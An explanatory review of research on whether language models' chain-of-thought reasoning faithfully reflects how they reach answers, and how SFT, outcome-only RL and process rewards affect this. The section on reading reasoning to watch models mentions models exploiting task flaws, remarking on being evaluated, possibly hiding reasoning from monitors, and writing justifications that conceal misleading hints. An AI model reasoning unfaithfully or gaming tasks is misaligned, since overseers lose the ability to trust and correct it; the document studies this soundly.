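# How training methods change the faithfulness of model reasoning

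## What it means for written reasoning to be faithful

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and everything it has written so far influences the next token. Chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text that the model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022) introduced it as a prompting method. Putting a few worked examples before a question led large models to write out intermediate steps and solve more arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. Developers have since trained models to reason like this without examples, often at great length.

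A model's written reasoning looks like a record of how it reached its answer. Faithfulness is how accurately that reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagined a judge who reads a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the attached explanation shows how the program made the forecast. The judge may be worst off when the explanation is convincing but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation only approximates the computation behind it, and anyone who looks for a case where the two differ will find one.

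Three main kinds of training shape a model's reasoning text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example texts token by token. In outcome-only reinforcement learning, it earns a reward for a correct final answer, whatever text came before it. With process rewards, it earns rewards for individual reasoning steps. None of these methods checks the text against the computation that produced the answer, so researchers have to determine their effect on faithfulness by experiment.

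### Two routes to an answer

A model writes its answer with both the question and its own reasoning in context, so the answer can arise in two ways. The question may shape the reasoning, which then shapes the answer. Or the question may determine the answer directly, in which case changing or removing the reasoning would not change the answer.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tested whether four models' answers on six tasks depended on their written reasoning, directly on the instructions, or on both. They altered the reasoning while holding the instructions fixed, then altered the instructions while holding the reasoning fixed. On grade-school word problems, putting random digits into GPT-3.5's reasoning cut its accuracy from 74% to 2%, while a sentence in the prompt suggesting a wrong answer had no effect when the reasoning was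 held fixed. When the model added six- and nine-digit numbers, scrambling the reasoning only lowered accuracy from 78% to 76%, but the misleading sentence lowered it to 23% even with the reasoning unchanged. Of the 24 pairings of model and task, ten showed both influences and only four showed the influence of reasoning alone. The models are old, and only statistically significant influences were counted, so weak ones may have been missed.

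Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect is direct and how much passes through an intermediate step, such as written reasoning. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) applied it by pairing a question with reasoning from a slightly different one. For example, a question about whether Poseidon is similar to Vulcan might be paired with an explanation of why Poseidon is similar to Neptune. GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given altered reasoning of this kind. This is probably not just because it ignored the text, since a careful reader would also reject reasoning that didn't match the question.

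Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used the same method on hints, which are cues planted in the prompt that point to a particular answer. Write *p*(prompt, reasoning) for the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer. Averaged over questions, the two effects are:

direct effect = *p*(hinted prompt, original reasoning) − *p*(plain prompt, original reasoning)

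indirect effect = *p*(plain prompt, reasoning written under the hint) − *p*(plain prompt, original reasoning)

Suppose the hinted answer starts at a probability of 0.10. Adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning raises it to 0.50, and swapping in the new reasoning without the hint raises it to 0.30. The direct effect is then 0.40 and the indirect effect 0.20, so the hint affects the answer partly through the reasoning but mostly by other routes. Zaman and Srivastava ran this calculation on three small open models, using a professor's opinion as the hint and reasoning that did not acknowledge it. The indirect effect differed reliably from zero on every task. The model they used to detect acknowledgements caught only 31% of them, so some of this reasoning may have mentioned the hint. Two of their other tests gave the same results when they kept only reasoning without hint words.

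### Dependence, disclosure and sufficiency

No single test can measure faithfulness, so researchers test narrower, related properties. *Causal dependence* is how much the answer changes when researchers edit or truncate the reasoning. *Disclosure* is whether the reasoning mentions the inputs that changed the answer. *Sufficiency* is whether a reader could recover the answer from the reasoning alone.

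An invented example shows how far apart these can come. The question reads: "A shop sells pens in packs of three, at £2 a pack. How much do twelve pens cost? (A) £6 (B) £8 (C) £9 (D) £24." A model answers B, correctly. Then an experimenter puts a sentence in front of the question, "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", and the model answers C. The hint moved the answer. Here are three texts that the model might have written on the way:

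| Reasoning before the answer C | Causal dependence | Disclosure | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shops often charge extra on larger orders, so the price must be higher than it looks." | Yes | No | No |
| "A professor has given a view on this one, and I will go along with it." | No | Yes | No |
| "Twelve pens make four packs. A pack costs £2.25. Four times £2.25 is £9." | No | No | Yes |

Suppose the model goes back to B when the experimenter deletes the remark about larger orders, even though the prompt still mentions the professor. The hint then affected the answer through a text that never mentions it, and a reader with only that text could not work out £9. Suppose also that deleting the remark about the professor changes nothing, because the model took C straight from the prompt. That remark reveals the hint's influence, but a reader without the prompt cannot tell which option the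 professor favoured. Deleting the arithmetic about packs also leaves the answer unchanged, and the arithmetic hides the professor's influence, but it leads any reader to £9 even with the final figure removed.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, express the contrast between dependence and sufficiency in terms of probability. Dependence is zero if the reasoning makes no difference to the answer once the question is fixed, and sufficiency is complete if the question adds no information about the answer once the reasoning is fixed. To measure sufficiency, they delete the answer from the reasoning, have a second model work out the answer from what remains with and without the question, and check whether the two results agree. They note that this test is lenient because reasoning with missing steps can pass it.

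Researchers disagree about how much written reasoning must disclose to be faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) hold that the text is faithful only if it reveals every critical cause of the answer. Zaman and Srivastava object that a short text has to leave things out, so one that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but they regard any notable amount of unfaithfulness as dangerous. The importance of disclosure depends largely on the reader's purpose. Someone looking for hidden influences on a model needs the text to disclose them, and evidence that the model used the text can't substitute for that.

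Disclosure also depends on which text one reads, since many models write their reasoning separately from the answer they show the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight models followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the visible answer. The count comes from keyword matching, which misses paraphrases and picks up words like "pattern" or "source" that can occur for other reasons.

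### The experiments of 2023

Concern about faithfulness took its current form in 2023, when Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts whose worked examples always had the correct option in the same position. The models often chose that position in the new question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong options and never mentioned the ordering. The study showed that models can fail to disclose what influenced their answers, but because its prompts were designed to mislead, it didn't show how common this is in ordinary use. It also didn't show whether the arguments contributed to the wrong answers.

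Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instead tested whether a model's answer causally depended on its written reasoning, without planting a cue. They took an assistant model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. They cut each sample short after every sentence in turn and checked what the model would answer from there. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. In a second test, another model inserted a mistake into one sentence and the original model continued from there. This test ranked the tasks in almost the same order.

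Two further tests covered other ways the text might mislead. Giving the model rows of dots in place of the reasoning did not raise accuracy, so extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning. Paraphrasing the reasoning barely lowered accuracy, so the model was probably not storing useful information in odd wording.

Dependence was a poor guide to how much the reasoning helped. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by about one point, yet LogiQA showed more dependence than every other test except AQuA. Dependence also varied with model size. On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion did. Lanham and colleagues suspected that a more capable model often has the answer before it starts to write. They did not equate low dependence with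 unfaithfulness, because reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer may still describe the real grounds for it. They could not check whether it did, because they had no separate way to observe the model's internal process.

### Correct steps and faithful steps

Checking a derivation line by line can show that it is correct, but not whether the model used it. Barez and colleagues cite a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. Researchers traced the activity inside the network and found that it partly relied on something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, which is a correct way to add but leaves out the lookup table.

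The mismatch also occurs when a written step is wrong. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model writes that a triangle's hypotenuse is 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 in a later step without mentioning the correction. A reader who followed the text literally would not reach the model's answer. When Bao and colleagues tested models on long addition problems, more than 60% of GPT-3.5's incorrect workings and 74% of GPT-4's ended in the right sum.

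Written reasoning can be faithful even when it is wrong. In one question from Lanham and colleagues, 30% of an imaginary people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. When an inserted mistake changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, found no such option, and chose 4.67%. The error affected the answer, as it should if the model is using the reasoning. Barez and colleagues do not strictly require faithful reasoning to be correct, since a model can itself reason badly. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and rule out human ratings of an explanation's quality as a test of faithfulness, because people can only rate how plausible the explanation seems.

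### Reading the reasoning to watch the model

Barez and colleagues estimated that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers involving chain of thought build a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text shows how the model reached its answer. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did so. These shares are approximate because a language model classified the papers from excerpts.

Developers also read the reasoning to notice misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues for this practice. Models that exploit a flaw in their task often say so in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Reasoning can show signs of goals that people would disapprove of before the model has done anything harmful. It can also expose a faulty test, for example when a model remarks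 that somebody is evaluating it.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. The first is necessity. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information passes upward through a fixed number of layers for each token, and only the written tokens carry results back down to the early layers. A long enough series of steps therefore has to pass through the text. The second reason is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues consider propensity much less reliable than necessity, since future models may have incentives to hide their reasoning.

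Monitorability is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) prefer it to faithfulness as a target because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a reasoning process and compare the text with it. They score whether a person can follow the text and whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer, which comes close to sufficiency. Five leading models of 2025 scored above 95% on both measures on hard problems they had solved. Emmons and colleagues distinguish monitorability from faithfulness because an unfaithful text can still score highly.

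An unfaithful explanation can still help users judge a system's answers. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words as its "reasons" whenever its answer is right, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would quickly learn when to distrust it, though every explanation it gives is false. Conversely, a faithful text is of little use to an observer who cannot judge it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied a model that looks for security holes in computer code. Suppressing an internal signal linked to the reasoning step "this is a vulnerability" changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for random signals, which suggests a modest causal link between what the model wrote and what it concluded. A jury of three language models then graded the analyses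 with access to the code, the reasoning and the reference answer. It got 42% exactly right, fewer than the 53% it would have scored by calling every analysis correct. Grading a technical argument is harder than spotting a stated intention to cheat, so the result is weak evidence about monitors that look for such intentions.

Korbak and colleagues called monitorability fragile, and training is a large part of the reason. When training rewards only correct answers, the text has no incentive to stay readable, and with enough such training it may drift away from readable language. Rewarding the reasoning itself could make a model reason more safely, or could make the text a less faithful reflection of how the model decides. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested only models trained on human ratings, and suspected that a model without that training would rely more on what it had just written.

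## What each kind of training rewards

Training adjusts a model's parameters to raise a number called the objective. Let *q* stand for the question, *c* for the chain of thought and *a* for the answer. *p*(*c* | *q*) is the probability that the model writes this chain of thought after the question, and *p*(*a* | *q*, *c*) is the probability that it then gives this answer. Each is a product of single-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token.

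### The three objectives

In SFT, somebody supplies the reasoning and the answer, and training raises the probability of both:

SFT objective = log *p*(*c* | *q*) + log *p*(*a* | *q*, *c*)

The first term measures how well the model predicts the example's reasoning, and the second measures how well it predicts the answer given that reasoning. A model can raise the second term by working from *c*, from *q* alone, or partly from each. The second term may also be a small part of the total. For example, if the reasoning is 200 tokens long and the answer is two, 200 of the 202 token predictions are for the wording of the reasoning.

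In outcome-only reinforcement learning the model writes its own texts. Let *R*(*a*) be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

outcome objective = average of *R*(*a*) over the texts that the model writes

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) treats the reasoning in this setting as a latent variable, an intermediate quantity that serves to make the correct answer more likely. Two pieces of reasoning that lead to the correct answer equally often receive the same reward, whatever they contain.

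To raise this average, the algorithm samples some texts and changes the parameters after each one:

update = (*R*(*a*) − *b*) × gradient of [log *p*(*c* | *q*) + log *p*(*a* | *q*, *c*)]

The gradient is the direction of change in the parameters that raises the bracketed quantity fastest. The baseline *b* is usually the average reward, so texts with above-average reward become more likely and the rest less likely. Subtracting the baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average.

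The term in brackets is the same as the SFT objective. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) shows this by writing several training methods as one formula. The methods differ in where the texts come from and in the number that multiplies each token's gradient, which is always 1 for SFT and depends on the reward in reinforcement learning.

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a standard algorithm for outcome-only training. GRPO samples a group of texts for each question (64 in the original work) and gives each one an "advantage":

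advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Process rewards add a score for each of the *K* steps in the reasoning, with a weight *w*:

process objective = average of [*R*(*a*) + *w* × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ)]

Some systems leave out *R*(*a*) and use the step scores alone. The scores usually come from a process reward model (PRM), a learned model that grades steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the score as the logarithm of the PRM's probability that the step is correct, given the question and the steps so far. It warns that a PRM may reward plausible-looking steps rather than valid ones.

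In the version of GRPO with process rewards, each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of all steps that end at or after that token. If three steps have normalised scores of +1, −0.5 and +0.5, tokens in the first step get 1, tokens in the second get 0 and tokens in the third get 0.5. The advantage of tokens in a step therefore depends on the scores of later steps as well as its own.

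None of the three methods checks the text against the computation behind the answer, because their formulas use only the question, the text, the answer, the scores and the model's token probabilities. Many systems also add a penalty to keep the model close to an earlier version of itself, but this penalty compares only probabilities. Two networks that give the same probability to every possible text therefore score equally, even if one adds by carrying digits and the other uses a lookup table.

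Ordinary training doesn't test whether the answer causally depends on the reasoning either. It scores the answer that follows the example's reasoning or the model's own. It never checks what the model would have answered if the reasoning had been different, so any faithfulness that results is a by-product.

### When the reward favours using the reasoning

That by-product can still be substantial. Take an invented model that relies on its written reasoning with probability *u* and otherwise answers directly from the question. It is right 90% of the time when it relies on the reasoning and 40% of the time when it answers directly. Its expected reward is

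0.9*u* + 0.4(1 − *u*) = 0.4 + 0.5*u*

Each unit of *u* adds 0.5, so moving from never using the reasoning to always using it raises the expected reward from 0.4 to 0.9. Outcome-only training pushes *u* upward, although nothing in the objective mentions *u*. The push depends entirely on how well the model does without the reasoning:

| Accuracy when answering directly | Expected reward | Change per unit of *u* |
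|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 + 0.5*u* | +0.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 − 0.05*u* | −0.05 |

In the second row, training no longer favours relying on the written reasoning, though the model may continue to write it carefully. In the third row, training favours ignoring the written reasoning, perhaps because the prompt gives the answer away.

SFT creates a similar incentive if the same percentages are the probabilities of the example's answer by each route. The answer term is then log(0.4 + 0.5*u*), which also rises with *u* and goes flat when direct answering reaches 90%. But the reasoning comes from the example, so the model learns to use text that someone else wrote.

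Step scores do not depend on *u*, so training on them improves the text even when *u* is zero and the model does not use the text to reach its answer. The scores can indirectly favour reliance if better steps raise the 90%.

The example is a simplification, since a real model has no single dial for reliance and the same parameters shape both the text and the answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proved a related result about correct reasoning. Let α be the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, β the chance after incorrect reasoning, *m* the share of sampled texts whose reasoning is correct, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. For large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

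correct reasoning: (1 − *m*)(α − β) ÷ σ

incorrect reasoning: −*m*(α − β) ÷ σ

With α = 0.9, β = 0.4 and *m* = 0.2, these come to +0.8 and −0.2. If α is greater than β, training makes correct reasoning more common, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

This doesn't show that the model uses the correct steps to reach its answer. If a model wrote a guess in its first line and then justified it, correct reasoning and correct answers would still go together, because a sound justification is easier to write when the guess is right. Training would then reinforce sound justifications that played no part in producing the answer.

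The case for outcome-only training is strongest on tasks that a model can't solve by answering directly. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied one such puzzle. The model sees a starting point and the links of two chains in arbitrary order, and has to name the end of the chain containing that point. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this reliably in a single step for chains of every length, though guessing between the two ends is right half the time.

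A one-layer model trained only on the final answer provably learns to write out the chain link by link if the training data includes enough easy cases that start near the end of a chain. Without these cases, the model's output hardly changes from its starting state, even after exponentially long training.

Even here, the reward did not favor the direct route; the model learned it because of how the learning process works. Ran-Milo and colleagues also constructed a model that moves back and forth along the correct chain any number of times before reaching the end, and it earns almost full reward. The proof covers a very simple model on an artificial task, so it shows that outcome rewards can produce reasoning the model uses to reach its answer, not that they usually do.

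*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using information theory, for models that read a worked solution and give a verdict on it. The model's reasoning must carry information about which steps are correct if three conditions hold: the model's internal state does not already settle the verdict before the model writes its reasoning, its verdicts are rarely wrong, and the verdict depends closely on whether the steps are correct. The first condition is the information-theoretic counterpart of a weak direct route. Even when all three conditions hold, a person might not be able to read this information in the text.

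### Why irrelevant sentences survive

Credit assignment means working out which parts of a text deserve the reward. Outcome-only training does this crudely, by giving every token in a text the same credit. Suppose a model writes four texts about the price of twelve pens, and two of them end in the right answer. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If one of the successful texts contains the irrelevant sentence "Pens come in many colours", each of its tokens gets +1, just like the tokens of "Twelve pens make four packs."

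Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, proved that this holds for every token in every text when the only reward comes at the end. This is because every position in a text leads to the same final reward, and GRPO subtracts the same group average from that reward at every position. The training signal therefore identifies which texts were good, but not which parts made them good.

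The irrelevant sentence about colours will also turn up in failed texts, where it gets −1. Over very many samples the positive and negative updates cancel, so such sentences don't become steadily more common. Training favours a sentence only if writing it at that point makes success more likely than the alternatives would. Real training uses small groups, so luck can strengthen a useless habit for a while. The outcome objective won't remove a harmless sentence, because the sentence doesn't lower the reward.

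By the same arithmetic, if all the texts in a group are right, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. Training on a question that a model always answers correctly therefore doesn't push it to use its reasoning or to stop using it.

Process rewards can direct credit more precisely, but only towards whatever the scorer measures. A PRM that checks only correctness might score an irrelevant step such as "Pens come in many colours" well because it is true. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) argues that GRPO reinforces useful derivations, repeated checks and abandoned attempts together. It proposes giving a step more credit when later reasoning uses its information and it contributes to the final answer. The method is meant to shorten reasoning without losing accuracy, but rewarding steps that later reasoning uses is closer to rewarding causal dependence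 than rewarding correctness is.

### How far outcome and process supervision differ

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from final answers doesn't need far more data than learning from graded steps, even though final answers give only crude information about which steps helped. Their method learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts, each with a total reward equal to the sum of hidden step rewards. It fits a step reward function whose sums match the recorded totals, then passes the estimated step rewards to any algorithm that needs them. The extra data required grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of steps.

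Jia and colleagues showed that errors in the estimated step rewards can't consistently cancel out at points that many attempts pass through. Errors cancel out when one step is scored too high and another too low, leaving the total correct. But what follows a shared point doesn't depend on how an attempt reached it, so large and variable errors before it would show up in the totals.

That argument works only if different attempts pass through the same situations. When a language model writes token by token, its situation is the whole text so far, so two attempts that have diverged never share a situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this setting the recorded data must cover whole texts rather than single steps, which can be exponentially more demanding. The theorem is therefore weaker support for outcome-only training of language models than it first appears.

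Later results put clearer bounds on the difference. Here *H* is the number of steps and ε is how far the result may fall short of the best possible:

- Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found that outcome labels require about *H*⁴/ε² recorded attempts, one factor of *H* more than the known minimum for step rewards. For 20 steps, that is roughly 20 times as many.
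- They also studied tasks in which an attempt succeeds only if every step does. Learning from outcomes can then require on the order of 2 to the power *H* attempts, or about a million for 20 steps, because nearly all attempts fail and a bare failure doesn't show where the mistake was.
- Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, considered learners that collect their own data. Outcome rewards are often efficient there too, but in some problems with only two steps they need exponentially more data than step rewards, as the number of features that determine the reward grows.

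All of these theorems measure how much data a learner needs to earn a high reward. They do not distinguish between a model that earns it through its reasoning and one that earns it in some other way.

Developers can also derive step rewards from final outcomes by having a model finish a text many times from a given point and counting the successes. Jia and colleagues proved that the best strategy stays the same if each step's reward is its advantage, meaning how much the step improves the expected outcome compared with what the model would typically do at that point. Using the expected outcome itself as the step reward can lead to a strategy that falls short of the best by at least a third of the maximum reward. This method rewards a promising position at every step, so a strategy can gain by staying in such positions instead of finishing well.

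Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, argue that GRPO, the standard outcome-only algorithm, already contains step rewards of this general kind. Texts in a group often begin with the same words. Suppose three texts share an opening and earn 1, 0 and 0. GRPO adjusts the probability of the shared words once for each text, and the three adjustments add up to the same update as giving the opening a reward of one third, the average for texts that start that way. Words that appear in only one text get that text's own reward. Sullivan and Koller prove that the two descriptions of the update are equivalent, assuming that the algorithm weights all tokens equally and makes one update per batch of texts.

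This is compatible with Mishra and colleagues' finding that every token in a text gets the same advantage, because the finer credit appears only when the updates from several texts are added together. In a training run with groups of six texts, Sullivan and Koller found overlaps that produced such step rewards in all but 12 of 6,700 groups. A few shared opening words are enough for a group to count, but the shared portion also grew considerably during training. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters and learned from a single set of mathematics problems.

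The hidden step rewards can also mislead. If the other three texts in the group each earn 0.5, the group average is about 0.42, and the shared opening, at 0.33, falls below it. GRPO then makes that opening less likely, even though it led to the best text in the group. To correct this, Sullivan and Koller divide each token's contribution by the number of texts that share it, which improved accuracy in most of their comparisons.

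In each case, the step's reward estimates how often texts with that opening succeed. An opening that states the right answer would score very well, and so would any reasoning the model added afterwards, whether or not that reasoning affected the answer.

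## Fine-tuning on human-written explanations

The first language models trained to explain their answers learned from explanations written by paid annotators. Most of the studies below use *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which adds such explanations to SNLI, a set of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair is labelled entailment if the second sentence follows from the first, contradiction if the two cannot both be true, and neutral otherwise. Annotators saw the pair and its correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential, and wrote an explanation that would make sense on its own. In one pair labelled contradiction, an adult "holds a stick" in one sentence and an adult is walking away "empty-handed" in the other. The explanation is that holding a stick implies using one's hands.

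An explanation written to justify an answer is called a rationale, and a model trained to produce both an answer and a rationale is called self-rationalizing. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) showed in *WT5?!* that ordinary fine-tuning is enough to build one. They used T5, a Google model that reads one text and writes another, and fine-tuned it on examples with the word "explain" before the input and an explanation after the label. For a film review, the text to imitate might be "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". When trained on 100 explanations instead of more than half a million, their larger model, with 11 billion parameters, still wrote e-SNLI explanations that resembled the annotators' more closely than the best earlier system's did. This suggests the model could already write explanations and was mostly learning the format.

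### What each order lets the explanation cause

A model writes from left to right, so the order of answer and explanation limits what the explanation can do.

| Order | How it works | What the explanation can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, then explain | The model writes a label, then a rationale for it | Nothing in that answer, which is already there |
| Explain, then answer | The rationale comes first, and the model (or a second one) reads it before answering | Some or all of the answer |
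| Both jointly | One network learns both tasks but produces the label and the rationale separately | Nothing in that answer, since neither output feeds into the other |

WT5 gives its answer before its explanation, so the explanation can't have produced the answer and can at best describe what did. In all three designs, training on explanations also changes the parameters that produce the answers, so it can change how a model answers even when the explanation comes after the answer.

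Explaining first makes the answer depend entirely on the explanation only when the explanation is the sole input used to choose the answer. Camburu and colleagues trained one network to write an explanation and a second to choose the label from that explanation alone. Accuracy was about 82%, against 84% for a network that answered first. The researchers also graded explanations for the first 100 test items by hand. The answer-first network's explanations were correct for 35% of the items it had labelled correctly. The figure for the networks that explained first was 50%, or 64% with a better mechanism for consulting the input. Part of that gap may come from tuning, because the researchers had selected the answer-first network for label accuracy alone.

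In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) pointed out a weakness in the two-network design. The first network must implicitly predict a label before it can generate an explanation supporting that label. The real decision may therefore happen inside the first network, and the explanation doesn't have to describe it.

The design also needs explanations that are sufficient on their own. e-SNLI instructed its annotators to write such explanations, and a model that read only the explanations chose the right label 97.7% of the time, against 98.7% when it also read the sentences. On one version of CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with less careful explanations, the figures were 68.6% and 80.8%. For example, the explanation "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" reasonably explains why people eat together, but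 it is hard to use without the question.

On the other version of CoS-E, Wiegreffe and colleagues compared explanations from a network given only the question with explanations from a model that had already written its answer. A reader model recovered the correct answer from the first kind 53% of the time and from the second kind 62%, so the explanations that played no part in producing the answer were more informative.

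### Writing to justify a label

Imitating annotators may not make a model's explanations faithful, because it can teach the model what a justification looks like without teaching it to describe its own computation. Annotators who see the label before they write look for words that will satisfy a reader rather than report how they reached the label. The explanation for each item is also fixed before training begins, so it doesn't depend on how the model reaches its answer. In SNLI, for example, the word "sleeping" in the second sentence appears mostly in contradictions. A model that responds to that word learns to write the same explanation as a model that compares the two sentences.

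Shortcuts of this kind are common in SNLI. Each label is supposed to describe the relation between two sentences, but Camburu and colleagues cite a finding that a network shown only the second sentence picks the correct label 67% of the time.

People's judgements of WT5 fit the argument. Narang and colleagues asked five raters whether each of 100 explanations supported its label, and took the majority view. Raters accepted 90% of the larger model's e-SNLI explanations but only 78% of those the annotators wrote. On automatic measures of similarity to the annotators' text, the model also scored higher than explanations the researchers wrote themselves, probably because it had learned the dataset's quirks. Narang and colleagues warned that the model might "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation", and their ratings could not rule this out.

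When Camburu and colleagues trained a network to write explanations from only the second sentence of each pair, about 7 of 100 were correct, while a similar network got 66 of the same 100 labels right. Since the second sentence is rarely enough to produce a correct explanation, even when it is enough to predict the label, a correct explanation is some evidence that the model has processed both sentences. But a single network could still use only the second sentence for the label and the full pair for the explanation. To find out whether that happens, researchers have to look for a link between the two outputs.

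### Do the answer and the explanation share a source?

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether answers and explanations were linked in a 220-million-parameter version of T5 that answered first and then explained. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the model's numerical representation of the input. If the noise disrupted only the answer or only the explanation, the two would be unlikely to come from closely connected processes. Both failed at about the same noise level. For example, when asked what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do, the model answered "have fun" and gave sensible reasons at noise levels up to 15. At 20, it gave neither a valid answer nor a sensible reason.

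In their second test, they used gradients to estimate which input words most influenced the label, hid the top 10%, 20% or 30%, and retrained the model. This made the explanations worse than hiding the same number of random words did. Hiding the words that most influenced the explanation likewise lowered the accuracy of the labels.

Wiegreffe and colleagues describe both results as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and the results fall well short of establishing it. Two unrelated processes reading the same sentence would also both fail if noise made it unreadable. A justification written purely to persuade would still have to mention the stick and the empty hands, because readers expect those words.

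### Can an observer predict the answer?

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, measured how far an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer. Their observer, or simulator, was another T5 model trained on the first model's outputs. An explanation can help too easily, by simply stating the answer. Hase and colleagues therefore split the explanations into those that leak, meaning that the simulator can recover the answer from the explanation alone, and those that do not. They then averaged the two groups equally:

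gain = simulator's accuracy with input and explanation − its accuracy with the input alone

leakage-adjusted score = ½ × (gain on leaking explanations + gain on non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. On those 80, the simulator's correct predictions rise from 64 to 72, a gain of 10 percentage points. On the other 20, they fall from 12 to 10, a loss of 10 points. The explanations raise overall accuracy by 6 points, but the adjusted score is zero.

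The adjustment matters because most explanations leak, including about 97% of the human ones in e-SNLI and 85% of those in CoS-E. Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with four designs, all built on T5 (scores in percentage points):

| Source of the explanations | e-SNLI | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 4.3 | 14.7 |
| Answer, then explain | 4.3 | −1.3 |
| Explain, then answer | 0.6 | 3.8 |
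| Explain every possible answer, then choose | 6.7 | 10.3 |
| Both jointly, as separate outputs | −15.8 | −7.1 |

Several of these scores have margins of error of around 4 points, so the small differences mean little. The negative scores in the last row are much clearer evidence that non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the simulator when they were generated in a separate output, without access to the label.

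Writing the explanation for a known answer avoids this problem, but it doesn't show that the answer causally depends on the explanation. The answer-first model matched the human score on e-SNLI with explanations that could not have affected its answers. The score measures how informative an explanation is about the answer, which is closer to sufficiency, except that the observer also sees the input. The score is also rough. When three of the researchers acted as the simulator on 600 items, their item-level scores correlated only 0.29 with the automatic ones.

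Crowd workers also rated the explanations from one to five. Their ratings showed little relation to the adjusted score. The best predictor of a rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. If readers prefer explanations that do this, annotators writing for readers will tend to produce them, and Hase and colleagues suggest that models trained on human explanations may concentrate on giving away the answer at the expense of other information.

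### Changing one word

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted words into the input until the model changed its answer, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned the insertion. In one case, the second of two input sentences read "A tall person in a suit", and the model answered "neutral" because not all men are tall. When "blue" was inserted before "suit", the model switched to "contradiction", since the man in the first sentence wore black. Its new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the color.

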